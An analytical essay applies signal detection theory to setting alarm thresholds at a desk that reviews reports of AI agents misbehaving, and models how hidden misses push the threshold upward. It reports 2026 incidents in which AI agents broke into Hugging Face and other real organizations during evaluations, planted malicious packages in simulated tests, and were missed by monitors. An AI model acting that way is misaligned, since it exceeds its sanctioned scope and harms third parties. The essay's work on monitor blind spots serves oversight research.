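# Setting an alarm threshold for AI misbehavior when missed catastrophes cannot be observed

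## The alarm decision and the outcomes nobody sees

An alarm threshold is the amount of evidence at which someone watching for danger acts. Radiologists reading scans have one, and so do jurors. The standard account of such thresholds is signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the 1950s. It distinguishes between how well an observer can tell dangerous cases from harmless ones and how readily the observer raises the alarm, which people often confuse. Much of the research on how people develop a threshold concerns observers who soon find out whether each decision was right. People who watch AI systems for catastrophic behavior lack this feedback on the most important error, which is failing to raise the alarm before a catastrophe. No such catastrophe has happened, and a miss would be discovered only when it was too late to learn from it.

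An AI developer might have a team that reviews reports of AI agents acting outside their instructions. These agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own, running code and using networks. The reports come from automated monitors, engineers, and occasionally an outside company that found something odd in its logs. Reviewers score each report for seriousness, then either file it or raise the alarm, which halts deployment of the model while people investigate.

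This desk is invented, but staff at OpenAI have faced the same decision. On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool there alerted staff to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In July, agents from OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on 41 of its production servers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a team at OpenAI had watched an agent use the same message board a month before the alert, and the company later wrote that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight". In June, the on-call staff had to decide based on a report and their sense of how serious it looked.

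### Two curves and a line

The desk's job is hard because harmless and dangerous reports can look alike. A broken tool can produce a frightening log, and an agent that is testing the limits of its network can leave a dull one. Here, a signal is a case that is dangerous, and noise is a harmless case that may look similar.

The idea of treating such overlap mathematically goes back to Gustav Fechner, who studied sensation in the nineteenth century. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, explains it with two small weights, one of 20 grams and one of 18. When someone lifts them repeatedly, the lighter one occasionally feels heavier, because random variation in the nervous system affects every sensation. A person who names the wrong weight on that trial is reporting what they felt, not guessing. Likewise, a reviewer who files away a dangerous report need not have been careless, since the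 report may have looked mild.

In the simplest version of the theory, the scores of harmless cases form a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the scores of dangerous cases form another with the same spread, further to the right. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime". The criterion is the score above which the observer raises the alarm. Every report then ends in one of four ways:

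| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Hit | Miss |
| Noise | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Suppose the scores of harmless and dangerous reports are normally distributed, with averages of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so that d' is 2. The criterion is 1, halfway between the averages. About 68% of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of its average, which leaves about 16% on each side. So about 16% of harmless reports score above 1 and set off false alarms, and about 16% of dangerous reports score below 1 and are missed. In general, if c is the criterion and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, the false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(c) and the miss rate is Φ(c − d').

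With d' fixed, no choice of c improves both. To see what this means in cases as well as percentages, suppose that 1,000 reports arrive in a year and that 10 of them are signals, a base rate of 1%. (The figure is made up; nobody knows the real one.)

| Criterion | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms in the year | Misses in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 495 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 157 | 1.6 |
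| 1.5 | 7% | 31% | 66 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 23 | 5 |

A company that halted deployment for 157 false alarms in a year would soon close its review desk. The pressure to raise the criterion is therefore strong and reasonable, but each increase causes more misses. A formula can set the criterion from the base rate and how much harm each kind of error does, but only better evidence can remove the trade-off between false alarms and misses, by moving the curves further apart.

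A moved criterion is easily mistaken for a change in ability. Wixted compares two people taking a memory test for faces. One recognizes 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognizes" 16% of the new ones. The other recognizes 98% of the old faces but also accepts half of the new ones. Both have a d' of about 2, so their memories are about equally good. The second person averages fewer correct answers across old and new faces (74% versus 84%) because they say "old" more readily.

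Judging an AI monitor by what it catches invites the same confusion. After three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises, Anthropic (2026) tested which of its automated monitors would have flagged them. Its cyber classifiers, which screen for hacking, would have blocked all three. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), probably because the task description identified the work as an offensive exercise. But these classifiers have a very low criterion, and they flag so much that Anthropic does not use them in security evaluations.

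A second result is harder to interpret. Another monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the worst of the incidents. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning, which kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, the figure rose to about 50%. The monitor may have become better at telling dangerous transcripts from harmless ones, or it may just have flagged more of everything. To find out which, one would also need its flag rate on harmless transcripts with the reasoning removed. Wixted calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test only one kind of case. The review desk will have the same problem, though in its case because it can't choose which kind it sees.

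### Three questions about a report

This report has not yet defined "dangerous", and the desk's decisions depend on the definition. Reviewers could be asking whether the behavior happened as described, whether it shows a lasting tendency that the model would act on again in similar conditions, or whether it would have led to catastrophe had nobody stepped in. An alarm that halts deployment is meant to prevent catastrophe, but investigation mostly establishes what happened.

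An agent's actions are usually on record, so people with access to the logs can establish what it did, given enough time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in its *Incident Report* (2026) that it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on July 28, 2026, and traced them to agents it was testing. Schneier quotes the resulting count in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The institute had run one challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. There were 19 such actions in all, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

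Even so, "as described" covers more than a list of actions. In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the model's fit with what its developers intend. According to that account, a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, and the models, told in the prompt that they had no connection, mistook real companies for part of the test. The later assessment kept the list of break-ins but changed the description. Anthropic now found that the models had leaned toward the convenient conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and it regretted having made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

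Finding a lasting tendency takes experiments, because one transcript shows only one of the things the model might have done. The best example is Anthropic's internal research model. After breaking into a company's application, it worked out that the target was real and stopped on its own, which the July account described as somewhat encouraging. Researchers then reran the model from the point where it had stopped, and it backed off in only about one rerun in twenty. Reviewers with only the original transcript would have rated the episode as fairly reassuring.

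Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope, and measured how often each model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious software package or breaking into a third party's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time, and two newer models did so 31% and 33% of the time. The gap is big enough to suggest that Mythos 5 differed from its successors. The absolute rates are much less informative, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, nobody knows how often ordinary use gives a model an impossible task, and models may have behaved differently if they correctly concluded that they were in a simulation. Investigators can therefore sometimes establish a tendency under the conditions they tested.

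No comparable experiment exists for catastrophe. If the desk halts deployment and nothing terrible follows, it cannot tell whether the alarm prevented a disaster or interrupted nothing. If the desk lets the model run, it can confirm that the danger was real only if the disaster happens. People still argue about the danger beforehand. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), experts traced the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents to preventable weaknesses in test environments that humans had built, and the article noted that the models were trying to complete their assigned tests "rather than going completely rogue". In CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), Scanlon and Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw in the OpenAI incident a problem that could have consequences far graver than a cyber breach.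 The two sides mostly agree on what the agents did but disagree on what such conduct would lead to, which the desk cannot learn from the logs.

The desk should not tune its alarm criterion on whether reports check out. A report can be accurate in every detail and concern something trivial, while a garbled report may point to the tendency that matters. This is an easy mistake to make, because staff who investigate their alarms will learn which reports checked out and will naturally count those as hits.

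### Who finds out, and when

Outcome feedback means being shown, after a decision, whether the case was a signal or noise. How much of it an observer gets depends on the setting:

| Condition | What the desk learns after an alarm | What it learns after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Full feedback | Signal or noise | Signal or noise |
| One-sided feedback | Signal or noise | Nothing |
| No feedback | Nothing | Nothing |
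| Catastrophe-only feedback | Nothing | Nothing, until a missed signal ends in catastrophe |

Many laboratory experiments give full feedback, showing the right answer on a screen after every trial, and most theories of how people learn a criterion start from this condition. An organization that investigates its alarms and files everything else gets one-sided feedback. The filed cases include both correct rejections and misses, and the organization can't tell them apart without investigating them.

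The made-up year of 1,000 reports shows how a one-sided record can mislead. With the criterion at 1, the desk raises about 165 alarms, and investigators find that about 8 of them, roughly 5%, were signals. With the criterion at 2, the desk raises only about 28 alarms, of which 5, or 18%, were signals. Judged by these alarms alone, the reviewers seem more than three times as accurate. But misses have risen from between one and two a year to five, and the desk doesn't see them because nobody checks the reports that didn't lead to an alarm.

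Under catastrophe-only feedback, silence carries little information, because a quiet month can follow either a correct rejection or a miss whose consequences haven't arrived. A real review desk would have several of these kinds of feedback at once. Its feedback would be one-sided on whether the behavior happened, and sometimes on whether the model has a lasting tendency, but catastrophe-only on whether catastrophe would have followed.

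Serious misses can stay hidden until someone has a reason to look, even when there are victims and complete logs, as the incidents of 2026 showed. Anthropic searched its past test runs only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organizations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. The search had skipped a set of transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January, while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. OpenAI apparently did not know for about a week that its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems, according to CNAS's reading of the evidence, and learned of it when Hugging Face publicly described the intrusion.

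### No borrowed misses either

People in many professions get poor feedback on their own decisions. If a patient goes to another hospital, the radiologist may never learn that she missed a tumor. But someone there records the later diagnosis, and researchers can collect thousands of such records to work out how often radiologists miss a given kind of tumor. Individual radiologists can then use other people's misses to set their own threshold for flagging a scan.

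*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligent AI, credits the exhaustive investigation of every airplane crash in the United States with keeping fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. Its other example is the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. Engineers traced the probable cause to a worn silver-plated wire near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later missions meant to land on the Moon did so. By contrast, according to the supplement, AI developers retrain a misbehaving model until the behavior becomes rare, without ever finding its cause.

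This resource is not available for an unprecedented catastrophe. No other company has a file of AI catastrophes that its reviewers missed, so there is no data for estimating how often such catastrophes follow a report of a given seriousness. Such a file may never exist, because the first catastrophe could leave nobody able to use it.

For smaller incidents, though, a shared record has begun to form. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" and published preliminary findings partly to help defenders calibrate, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Nine days later, Anthropic published three more incidents. People still disagree about whether they can learn much about a large disaster from a record of small ones.

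### Will lesser incidents serve as warnings?

People in AI safety call an early, survivable disaster a "warning shot". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that such events may happen but are unlikely to do much good. A system capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes first, so any disaster that people survive will come from a much weaker system, and they will draw lessons about that system. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might respond that the world needs better AI to defend against pandemics. Warning signs also tend to appear in their least worrying form, in contrived laboratory settings and in a small fraction of runs, so people are already used to them when new ones appear.

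Skeptics rely heavily on COVID-19 here. Risky research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unhindered after the pandemic, even though experts could not rule out that a laboratory leak had caused it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which grades kinds of AI incident by how likely society would be to respond, also describes the pandemic, with its 15 to 35 million excess deaths, as an immense harm that did not lead to adequate prevention.

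Others think that usable warnings are likely or have already come. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects spread through the economy slowly, with speed limits at every stage. If that is right, there should be time for many small failures before any large one. Scanlon and Egan call the Hugging Face breach a warning shot. So does Nate Soares, a prominent skeptic and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whom DLN News (2026) quoted as saying that "we've got to take this as a warning shot" and stop making models smarter.

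On August 3, 2026, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called in OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its data. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz quotes Representative Ted Lieu presenting the AI Kill Switch Act and citing the breach as one reason for the bill.

But Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) points out that little about the breach was new. In November 2025 Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state hacking group used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations. Congress held a low-key hearing and moved on. An attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies, and hardly anyone noticed. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed, deep inside a 244-page document, that a model had broken out of its test environment. The essay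 speculates that the summer's incidents drew attention partly because the companies themselves said they mattered.

People also drew different lessons from the Hugging Face breach. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* used it to make a case for open models, arguing that a closed model had carried out the attack, guardrails had kept other closed models from helping the defense, and an open model had helped.

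The events of 2026 count against the most pessimistic expectation, that people would ignore anything short of disaster. They don't weaken the skeptics' main argument, since visible failures by today's models cannot show that a far more capable system would also fail visibly. And if Digital Spirits is right about why one incident got public attention when earlier ones didn't, public reaction is a poor substitute for feedback on outcomes, because a review desk that waited to see which of its reports caused an outcry would be learning what attracts publicity.

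The camps come close to agreeing on one practical point, the need to prepare early. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that since the response to an incident could plausibly turn out well or badly, there is much to gain from deciding how to respond before panic and incentives influence the decision. The 2025 skeptics also wanted preparation to start at once, so that people would be ready to use any warning that came. For a desk, this might mean agreeing in advance on a list of events that count as alarms.

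## How observers learn a criterion when outcomes are shown

A list of events that count as alarms settles only the clear cases. Most reports are ambiguous, and a reviewer needs a criterion to judge them. In the laboratory, people and animals learn a criterion by making hundreds of decisions and seeing the outcomes. Signal detection theory describes the criterion they end up with but not how they learn it, so psychologists have added learning rules to the theory.

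### A fixed step after every case

The mathematician Mark Kac proposed the oldest of these rules in 1962, and Dorfman and Biderman developed it in 1971, so it goes by the name of the Kac-Dorfman-Biderman model. After each case the observer sees whether it was signal or noise and moves the criterion, c, by a fixed step:

| Outcome | New criterion |
|---|---|
| False alarm | c + Δ(false alarm) |
| Correct rejection | c + Δ(correct rejection) |
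| Miss | c − Δ(miss) |
| Hit | c − Δ(hit) |

Each Δ is zero or positive. The criterion goes up after noise and down after a signal, so the response that was correct for the last case becomes a little more likely on the next one. The observer's own response affects only the size of the step.

Suppose a reviewer trains on simulated reports whose scores, as before, average 0 for harmless reports and 2 for dangerous ones. She starts with her criterion at 1 and moves it by 0.2 after an error and by 0.1 after a correct decision. The last column shows the criterion of a colleague who sees the same ten reports but moves it only after errors.

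| Trial | Case | Score | Outcome | Her criterion afterwards | Colleague's criterion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noise | 0.3 | Correct rejection | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Signal | 2.4 | Hit | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Noise | 1.3 | False alarm | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | Signal | 1.1 | Miss | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | Noise | −0.6 | Correct rejection | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 6 | Noise | 0.9 | Correct rejection | 1.2 | 1.0 |
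| 7 | Signal | 1.9 | Hit | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 8 | Signal | 0.8 | Miss | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 9 | Noise | 1.1 | False alarm | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Noise | 0.5 | Correct rejection | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The report on trial 4 scored 1.1. That score would have triggered an alarm on trial 3, but the false alarm on that trial raised both criteria to 1.2. Under any rule of this kind, a decision depends partly on the cases that came before it, even if they are unrelated.

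Her small steps after correct decisions do little harm here, because four reports in ten are dangerous. At the invented review desk, where only 1% are dangerous, the same steps would push her criterion up until she never raised the alarm. In a year of 1,000 reports, the 990 harmless ones would each raise her criterion by at least 0.1, and the 10 dangerous ones would each lower it by at most 0.2.

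### Why learning from errors settles

The colleague's version has a resting point, which takes only a few lines to derive. Let p be the base rate, F(c) the false-alarm rate and M(c) the miss rate at criterion c. On an average trial, false alarms push the criterion up by Δ(false alarm) × (1 − p) × F(c), and misses pull it down by Δ(miss) × p × M(c). It stops moving on average where the two are equal:

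Δ(false alarm) × (1 − p) × F(c) = Δ(miss) × p × M(c)

Raising the criterion makes false alarms rarer and misses more common. If the criterion is too high, the extra misses lower it, and if it is too low, the extra false alarms raise it. The upward and downward adjustments balance at only one point, and the criterion keeps fluctuating around that point because their size never shrinks.

When the two steps are the same size, they cancel, leaving (1 − p)F = pM. False alarms and misses are then equally common. The share of cases that set off the alarm is p(1 − M) + (1 − p)F, which equals p because the false alarms exactly replace the missed signals. The observer therefore raises the alarm as often as signals occur, though not necessarily on the right cases. Psychologists call this probability matching, and they often find it in people. Stüttgen, Dietl and colleagues write in *Influence of reinforcement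 and its omission on trial-by-trial changes of response bias* that this is why many researchers believe people adjust their criterion only after errors.

Matching the base rate can be a bad policy when signals are rare. At the review desk, with d' of 2 and equal steps, the criterion would settle near 2.5. The desk would raise about 10 alarms a year, roughly 7 of them false, and would miss roughly 7 of the 10 dangerous reports. To keep the criterion at 1, the step after a miss would have to be 99 times the step after a false alarm. If each false alarm raised the criterion by 0.01, each miss would have to lower it by 0.99, or about one standard deviation. The desk would miss only one or two dangerous reports a year at that setting, so one unnoticed miss would make a large difference to the criterion.

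### Why learning from success runs away

A learner who adjusts the criterion only after correct decisions raises it after a correct rejection and lowers it after a hit. Suppose half the reports are dangerous and the two steps are the same size, so that the criterion balances at 1. If a chance run of harmless reports raises it to 1.5, the reviewer correctly rejects 93% of harmless reports but catches only 69% of dangerous ones. Upward steps now outnumber downward ones, so the criterion keeps rising and hits become rarer. Eventually she never raises the alarm, and each harmless report she correctly rejects pushes the criterion higher. A chance run of dangerous reports would instead have led her to raise the alarm on everything. Dorfman and Biderman rejected this version for that reason.

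Stüttgen, Kasties and colleagues (2013), in *Suboptimal criterion setting in a perceptual choice task with asymmetric reinforcement*, rescued it with a leak. They measured the criterion from a neutral point midway between the two categories and let it slip back toward that point on every trial:

c(next) = γ × c(now) + δ × (1 after a rewarded rejection, −1 after a rewarded alarm, 0 after no reward)

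Here γ, the leak factor, lies between 0 and 1, and δ is the step. (The animals in these experiments chose between two responses rather than raising an alarm, but the arithmetic is the same.) With γ at 0.99, the criterion loses 1% of its distance from neutral on each trial, and the effect of any one reward halves in about 69 trials. The criterion rests where the pull back to neutral equals the average push from rewards:

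(1 − γ) × c = δ × (share of trials with a rewarded rejection − share with a rewarded alarm)

The assumption that older events fade also appears in Treisman and Williams's criterion-setting theory of 1984.

An experiment with pigeons tested the leaky rule against simple maximizing. The birds learned to sort six shades of gray into two categories. Correct answers were rewarded half the time for five of the shades and never for the sixth. A bird that maximized its food would hardly react when the lightest or darkest shade went unrewarded, because it would classify such an easy shade correctly at any sensible criterion and would gain nothing by moving the criterion. It would react most when the unrewarded shade was near the boundary. The leaky rule predicts the reverse, because easy shades bring in the most food and losing one upsets the balance of rewards the most. The birds' bias did grow with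 the distance of the unrewarded shade from the boundary, so their criterion followed the rewards they received, even though they got less food as a result.

### Rules that follow the payoff

Busemeyer and Myung (1992), in *An Adaptive Approach to Human Decision Making*, proposed that people find a criterion the way a walker in fog finds a hilltop. The observer compares the last two trials. If the last change in the criterion came with a better payoff, the observer moves the same way again, and if the payoff got worse, the observer turns around. With c₁ and v₁ as the latest criterion and payoff, and c₂ and v₂ as the ones before, the rule is:

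h = (v₁ − v₂) × (c₁ − c₂)

c(next) = c₁ + λ × m(h) + (1 − λ) × ε

The function m turns h into a step of limited size with the same sign. The term ε is a step in a random direction, which helps the search leave a small hill when a larger one is nearby, and λ sets how much of the movement is deliberate. The formula has no separate terms for hits and misses, so an observer who receives the payoff could adjust the criterion this way without knowing which kind of error had occurred.

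Thirty-six students played physicians in a test of the rule. On each of 150 trials in a session, a student chose a cutoff on a medical test, and the computer used it to diagnose 1, 3 or 15 patients. One kind of misdiagnosis lost four times as many points as the other, counting both the penalty and the missed reward for a correct answer. In one session, the two correct diagnoses earned 50 and 200 points, and the corresponding errors lost 100 and 400. In the other, correct diagnoses earned 100 and 50 points, and the corresponding errors lost 50 and 550. The total loss from each error was the same in both sessions (150 and 600 points), so a learner who corrected errors in proportion to that loss should have done equally well in both. A hill climber who saw one patient at a time should have struggled in the session where the largest reward was 100 points, because that reward went to a diagnosis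 that pulled the cutoff the wrong way.

| Patients per trial | Payoffs | Cutoff on the right side, trials 1–10 | Trials 11–50 | Trials 51–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top prize 200 | 44% | 60% | 63% |
| 1 | Top prize 100 | 52% | 40% | 39% |
| 15 | Top prize 200 | 63% | 92% | 87% |
| 15 | Top prize 100 | 61% | 85% | 94% |

The students learned under both sets of payoffs when each trial had 15 patients, but got worse under the misleading set when each trial had only one. This happened even though they received complete feedback and the best cutoff never changed. Each group had only 12 students, and the task encouraged hill climbing because students had to name a cutoff and then saw the points it earned. The result still suggests that people learn poorly from single outcomes when a rare, large loss matters more than frequent small gains.

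The psychologist Ido Erev extended the idea of learning from payoffs in 1998. In his model, the observer has a range of possible cutoffs, each with its own strength, and picks one at random on each trial, favoring stronger ones. A good payoff strengthens the cutoff just used and, to a lesser degree, its neighbors, while old strengths fade. The observer's criterion seems to move gradually because the odds of picking each cutoff change, not because the observer adjusts a single criterion.

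Another line of work starts from animal learning. Richard Herrnstein's matching law of 1961 holds that animals divide their responses between two options in proportion to the rewards each has brought. In the general form, the ratio of responses equals the ratio of rewards raised to a power a. This power is usually below 1, so animals favor the more rewarded option less strongly than its share of the rewards would predict. Stüttgen and colleagues trained four rats to tell two bursts of noise apart and varied how often they rewarded each correct answer. They fitted three fixed-step rules with a leak, which learned from rewards, from missing rewards or from both. All three failed to capture essential parts of the behavior, and a version of the matching law did better.

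Members of the same group then asked what step sizes would lead to matching. Their answer keeps the rule that only rewarded responses move the criterion but lets the size of the step depend on where the criterion already is. With c measured from neutral:

step up after a rewarded rejection = Δ(max) / (1 + e^(c/a))

step down after a rewarded alarm = Δ(max) / (1 + e^(−c/a))

If a is 0.7 and the criterion is one unit above neutral, a step further up is 19% of the maximum and a step back down is 81%. A criterion that has moved far in one direction therefore needs many rewards to move further but only a few to return. The criterion settles where c = a × ln(rewarded rejections / rewarded alarms). This rule fits the data from the four rats better than the leaky rule does, although it cannot reproduce the brief overshoot that some rats showed after the rewards changed. It is also stable without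 any input from errors, so it might suit an observer who never sees a miss, provided that something supplies the reward for correct rejections.

### People shift too little

When one kind of error carries a larger penalty than the other, the criterion that maximizes payoff differs from the one that minimizes errors. People usually settle between the two, which Busemeyer and Myung call one of the robust findings in the field. People come closer to the best criterion when the frequency of signals changes than when the payoffs change, but they often adjust too little even to changes in frequency.

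In one experiment, 140 undergraduates diagnosed invented patients from the height of a bar on a screen. A correct diagnosis of one disease earned 3 points, a correct diagnosis of the other earned 1, and errors earned nothing. Every student first practiced with equal payoffs until performance was close to ideal, so they knew what the two diseases looked like. With d' of 1, earning the most points under unequal payoffs meant letting accuracy drop from 69% to 61%. After each decision or each group of five, half the students saw what correct answers would have earned, while the others saw what the best decision rule would have earned, mistakes included. The type of feedback made no difference early on, but in the last block, which had no feedback, the students who had seen the best rule's earnings used a criterion closer to the ideal.

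In a second experiment, eight people received both kinds of feedback. When d' was 1, the ideal criterion was 1.10 standard deviations from the midpoint, and their criteria fell short of it by 0.34 on average. When d' was 2.2, the ideal criterion was 0.50 from the midpoint, and theirs fell short by 0.25.

There are two main explanations for why people miss the best-paying criterion. First, payoffs barely change near that criterion, so they give a learner little guidance. In Busemeyer and Myung's task the best cutoff was 18.5, but any positive cutoff earned nearly as much. Second, people may care about being right even when the experimenter pays them for something else. Their criterion would then be a compromise, w × (most accurate criterion) + (1 − w) × (best-paying criterion), where w is the weight they give to accuracy. In the second experiment, the flat payoff curve was enough to explain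 early learning, but explaining later learning took both ideas. With practice, w generally fell when people saw the best rule's earnings, but it stayed high when they saw what correct answers would have earned.

A review desk could easily reproduce that second condition. If its reviewers learn after each report only whether they were right, the feedback trains them to be accurate, even though the desk exists because a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

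### Rewards move rats and pigeons, missing rewards hardly do

Error-based learning may be the usual account of how people learn a criterion, but the most detailed recent experiments on animals suggest that they do not learn this way. de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, trained four rats to sort five chords as low or high by poking their noses into one of two ports. Each set of conditions usually lasted ten sessions of about 500 trials, long enough for the criterion to settle. The researchers chose conditions in which the criterion would differ depending on whether the rats learned from rewards, from missing rewards or from both.

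The researchers then measured how much an outcome affected the rat's next choice. A reward on the previous trial had a weight of 0.43 in favor of repeating the rewarded response, while a missing reward had a weight of −0.08. But the plain reward rule also fitted badly until the researchers added two features. First, rewards moved the criterion further when the chord was hard to classify, presumably because the rat had been less sure of getting one. Second, the point where the criterion settled depended on each side's share of the rewards, not their total. When the researchers cut overall rewards by about half, the criterion settled in nearly the same place. Four pigeons that sorted shades of gray for food showed the same pattern.

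The rats collected about 97% of the rewards they could have earned, so their way of learning worked well in these conditions. The pigeons in the 2013 study learned in a similar way but ended up with poor criteria.

De la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues point out that a missing reward was often ambiguous. In the lean conditions, about half of the correct responses earned nothing, so an unrewarded animal could not know whether it had made a mistake. It may also have been distracted or trying something out. A reward always meant that the response was correct. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with clearer or more unpleasant consequences for errors. Until someone does, the result supports the conclusion that animals learn little from an outcome that could mean several things, but not the broader conclusion that observers ignore their errors. Someone who files a report and hears nothing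 more also gets an ambiguous outcome.

### Do observers store a criterion at all?

All the fixed-step rules assume that the observer keeps a number in memory and compares each case with it. Observers may instead learn which response goes with which kind of case. The criterion would then be only the point on the scale where their response changes.

Crossley, Pelzer and Ashby (2026), in *Is There a Criterion in Criterial Learning?*, tried to determine whether people learn a cutoff by remembering a number or by strengthening a link between a case and a response. If they remember a number, it should blur over time, so a long pause between trials should hurt learning. If they strengthen a link, a pause between the response and the feedback should hurt learning, because the memory of what they just saw and did is fading. The researchers gave 59 students a series of problems with striped patterns.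 They told the students the rule (for example, thick bars are "A" and thin bars are "B"), so the students had to find only the cutoff. One group waited 3.5 seconds for feedback, another waited 3.5 seconds between trials, and a control group waited half a second for both.

The group given delayed feedback learned more slowly than either of the other groups, by about one standard deviation, while the long pause between trials made no detectable difference. In a companion experiment, 34 students had to discover which feature mattered but did not have to find a cutoff, and the delay had no significant effect. In simulations, models without a stored criterion nearly always reproduced the main result, but models with one did so only if the researchers assumed that delay weakens the updating itself.

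The evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers excluded more than a quarter of the students in the main experiment as poor performers, and a footnote reports that the difference between the groups disappears when those students are included. In the companion experiment, the difference in the number of problems solved was close to significant (p = 0.06), so the delay may have hurt there too. But doubt about stored criteria predates this experiment. Kalish and Kruschke (1997), in *Decision Boundaries in One-Dimensional Categorization*, found no sign of a single cutoff in most of their participants.

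A third possibility is that people remember examples. In *Suboptimal Criterion Learning in Static and Dynamic Environments*, participants either classified tilted ellipses or set the criterion explicitly by rotating a line before the next ellipse appeared. In most conditions, the best-fitting model was one in which people estimated each category's average from recent examples and used those estimates to set the criterion. The criterion kept moving even after long training, including in conditions where the task stayed the same.

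These disagreements matter less than they might seem to for setting a stable alarm threshold, because in every account the criterion depends on observers continuing to see outcomes. None of the experiments found a criterion that settled and then stayed the same without them.

### What the rules need to know

The rules differ in what moves the criterion, and so in what an observer has to find out:

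| Rule | Needed after an alarm | Needed after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps, errors only | Whether it was a false alarm | Whether it was a miss |
| Rewards with a leak | Whether it was a hit | Whether it was a correct rejection |
| Matching-law steps | Whether it was a hit | Whether it was a correct rejection |
| Hill climbing | The payoff | The payoff, including the loss from any miss |
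| Erev's competing cutoffs | The payoff | The payoff, including the loss from any miss |
| Links between cases and responses | Whether the alarm was right, preferably within seconds | Whether silence was right, preferably within seconds |
| Averages of recent examples | Signal or noise | Signal or noise |

Every rule has an entry in the last column, and a review desk with one-sided feedback learns nothing listed there. The two rules that learn from rewards need confirmed correct rejections instead of observed misses, but this leads to the same problem, because confirming that a case was harmless requires ruling out a miss.

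## What the learning rules do when misses are hidden

Reviewers who never learn the outcomes of the reports they filed still use some criterion to judge the next one. How that criterion shifts depends on how they treat the missing outcomes, and ignoring them is one way of treating them.

### Only the upward steps are left

With full feedback, a reviewer who learns from errors raises the criterion after false alarms and lowers it after misses, and it settles where the two balance. But a reviewer who files a dangerous report and hears nothing more has no error to react to. Hiding the misses therefore removes every downward step. If p is the base rate and F(c) the false-alarm rate at criterion c, the average movement per case becomes

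expected step = Δ(false alarm) × (1 − p) × F(c)

All three factors are positive. F(c) shrinks as the criterion rises, but the tail of a normal distribution never reaches zero, so the expected step is positive at every criterion. The criterion therefore no longer has a resting point and can only rise.

It climbs more and more slowly, because each step requires a false alarm and a higher criterion produces fewer of them. At criterion c, the next false alarm arrives after 1 / ((1 − p) × F(c)) cases on average. When nearly all cases are noise and c is 2 or more, these waits add up to roughly

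n ≈ √(2π) × e^(c²/2) / Δ

Solving for the criterion after n cases gives

c ≈ √(2 × ln(0.4 × Δ × n))

So the criterion grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of cases, which is very slow growth.

The invented review desk shows what this means in practice. As before, d' is 2, the desk receives 1,000 reports a year and 10 of them are dangerous. Suppose the criterion starts at 1 and each false alarm raises it by 0.05, so that 20 false alarms raise it by one standard deviation. (The step size is made up, and halving it would double all the waiting times.)

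| Criterion | Reports needed to get there from the row above | Miss rate | False alarms in a year | Share of alarms that are signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | 16% | 157 | 5% |
| 2 | about 350 | 50% | 23 | 18% |
| 3 | about 4,300 | 84% | 1.3 | 54% |
| 4 | about 140,000 | 98% | 0.03 | 88% |

The first climb takes about four months, the second more than four years and the third about 140 years. Throughout, the desk's record of alarms keeps looking better. The slowing drift is little comfort, because the miss rate triples in the first four months, and a system that screened a million transcripts a day under the same rule would finish the third climb in a few hours.

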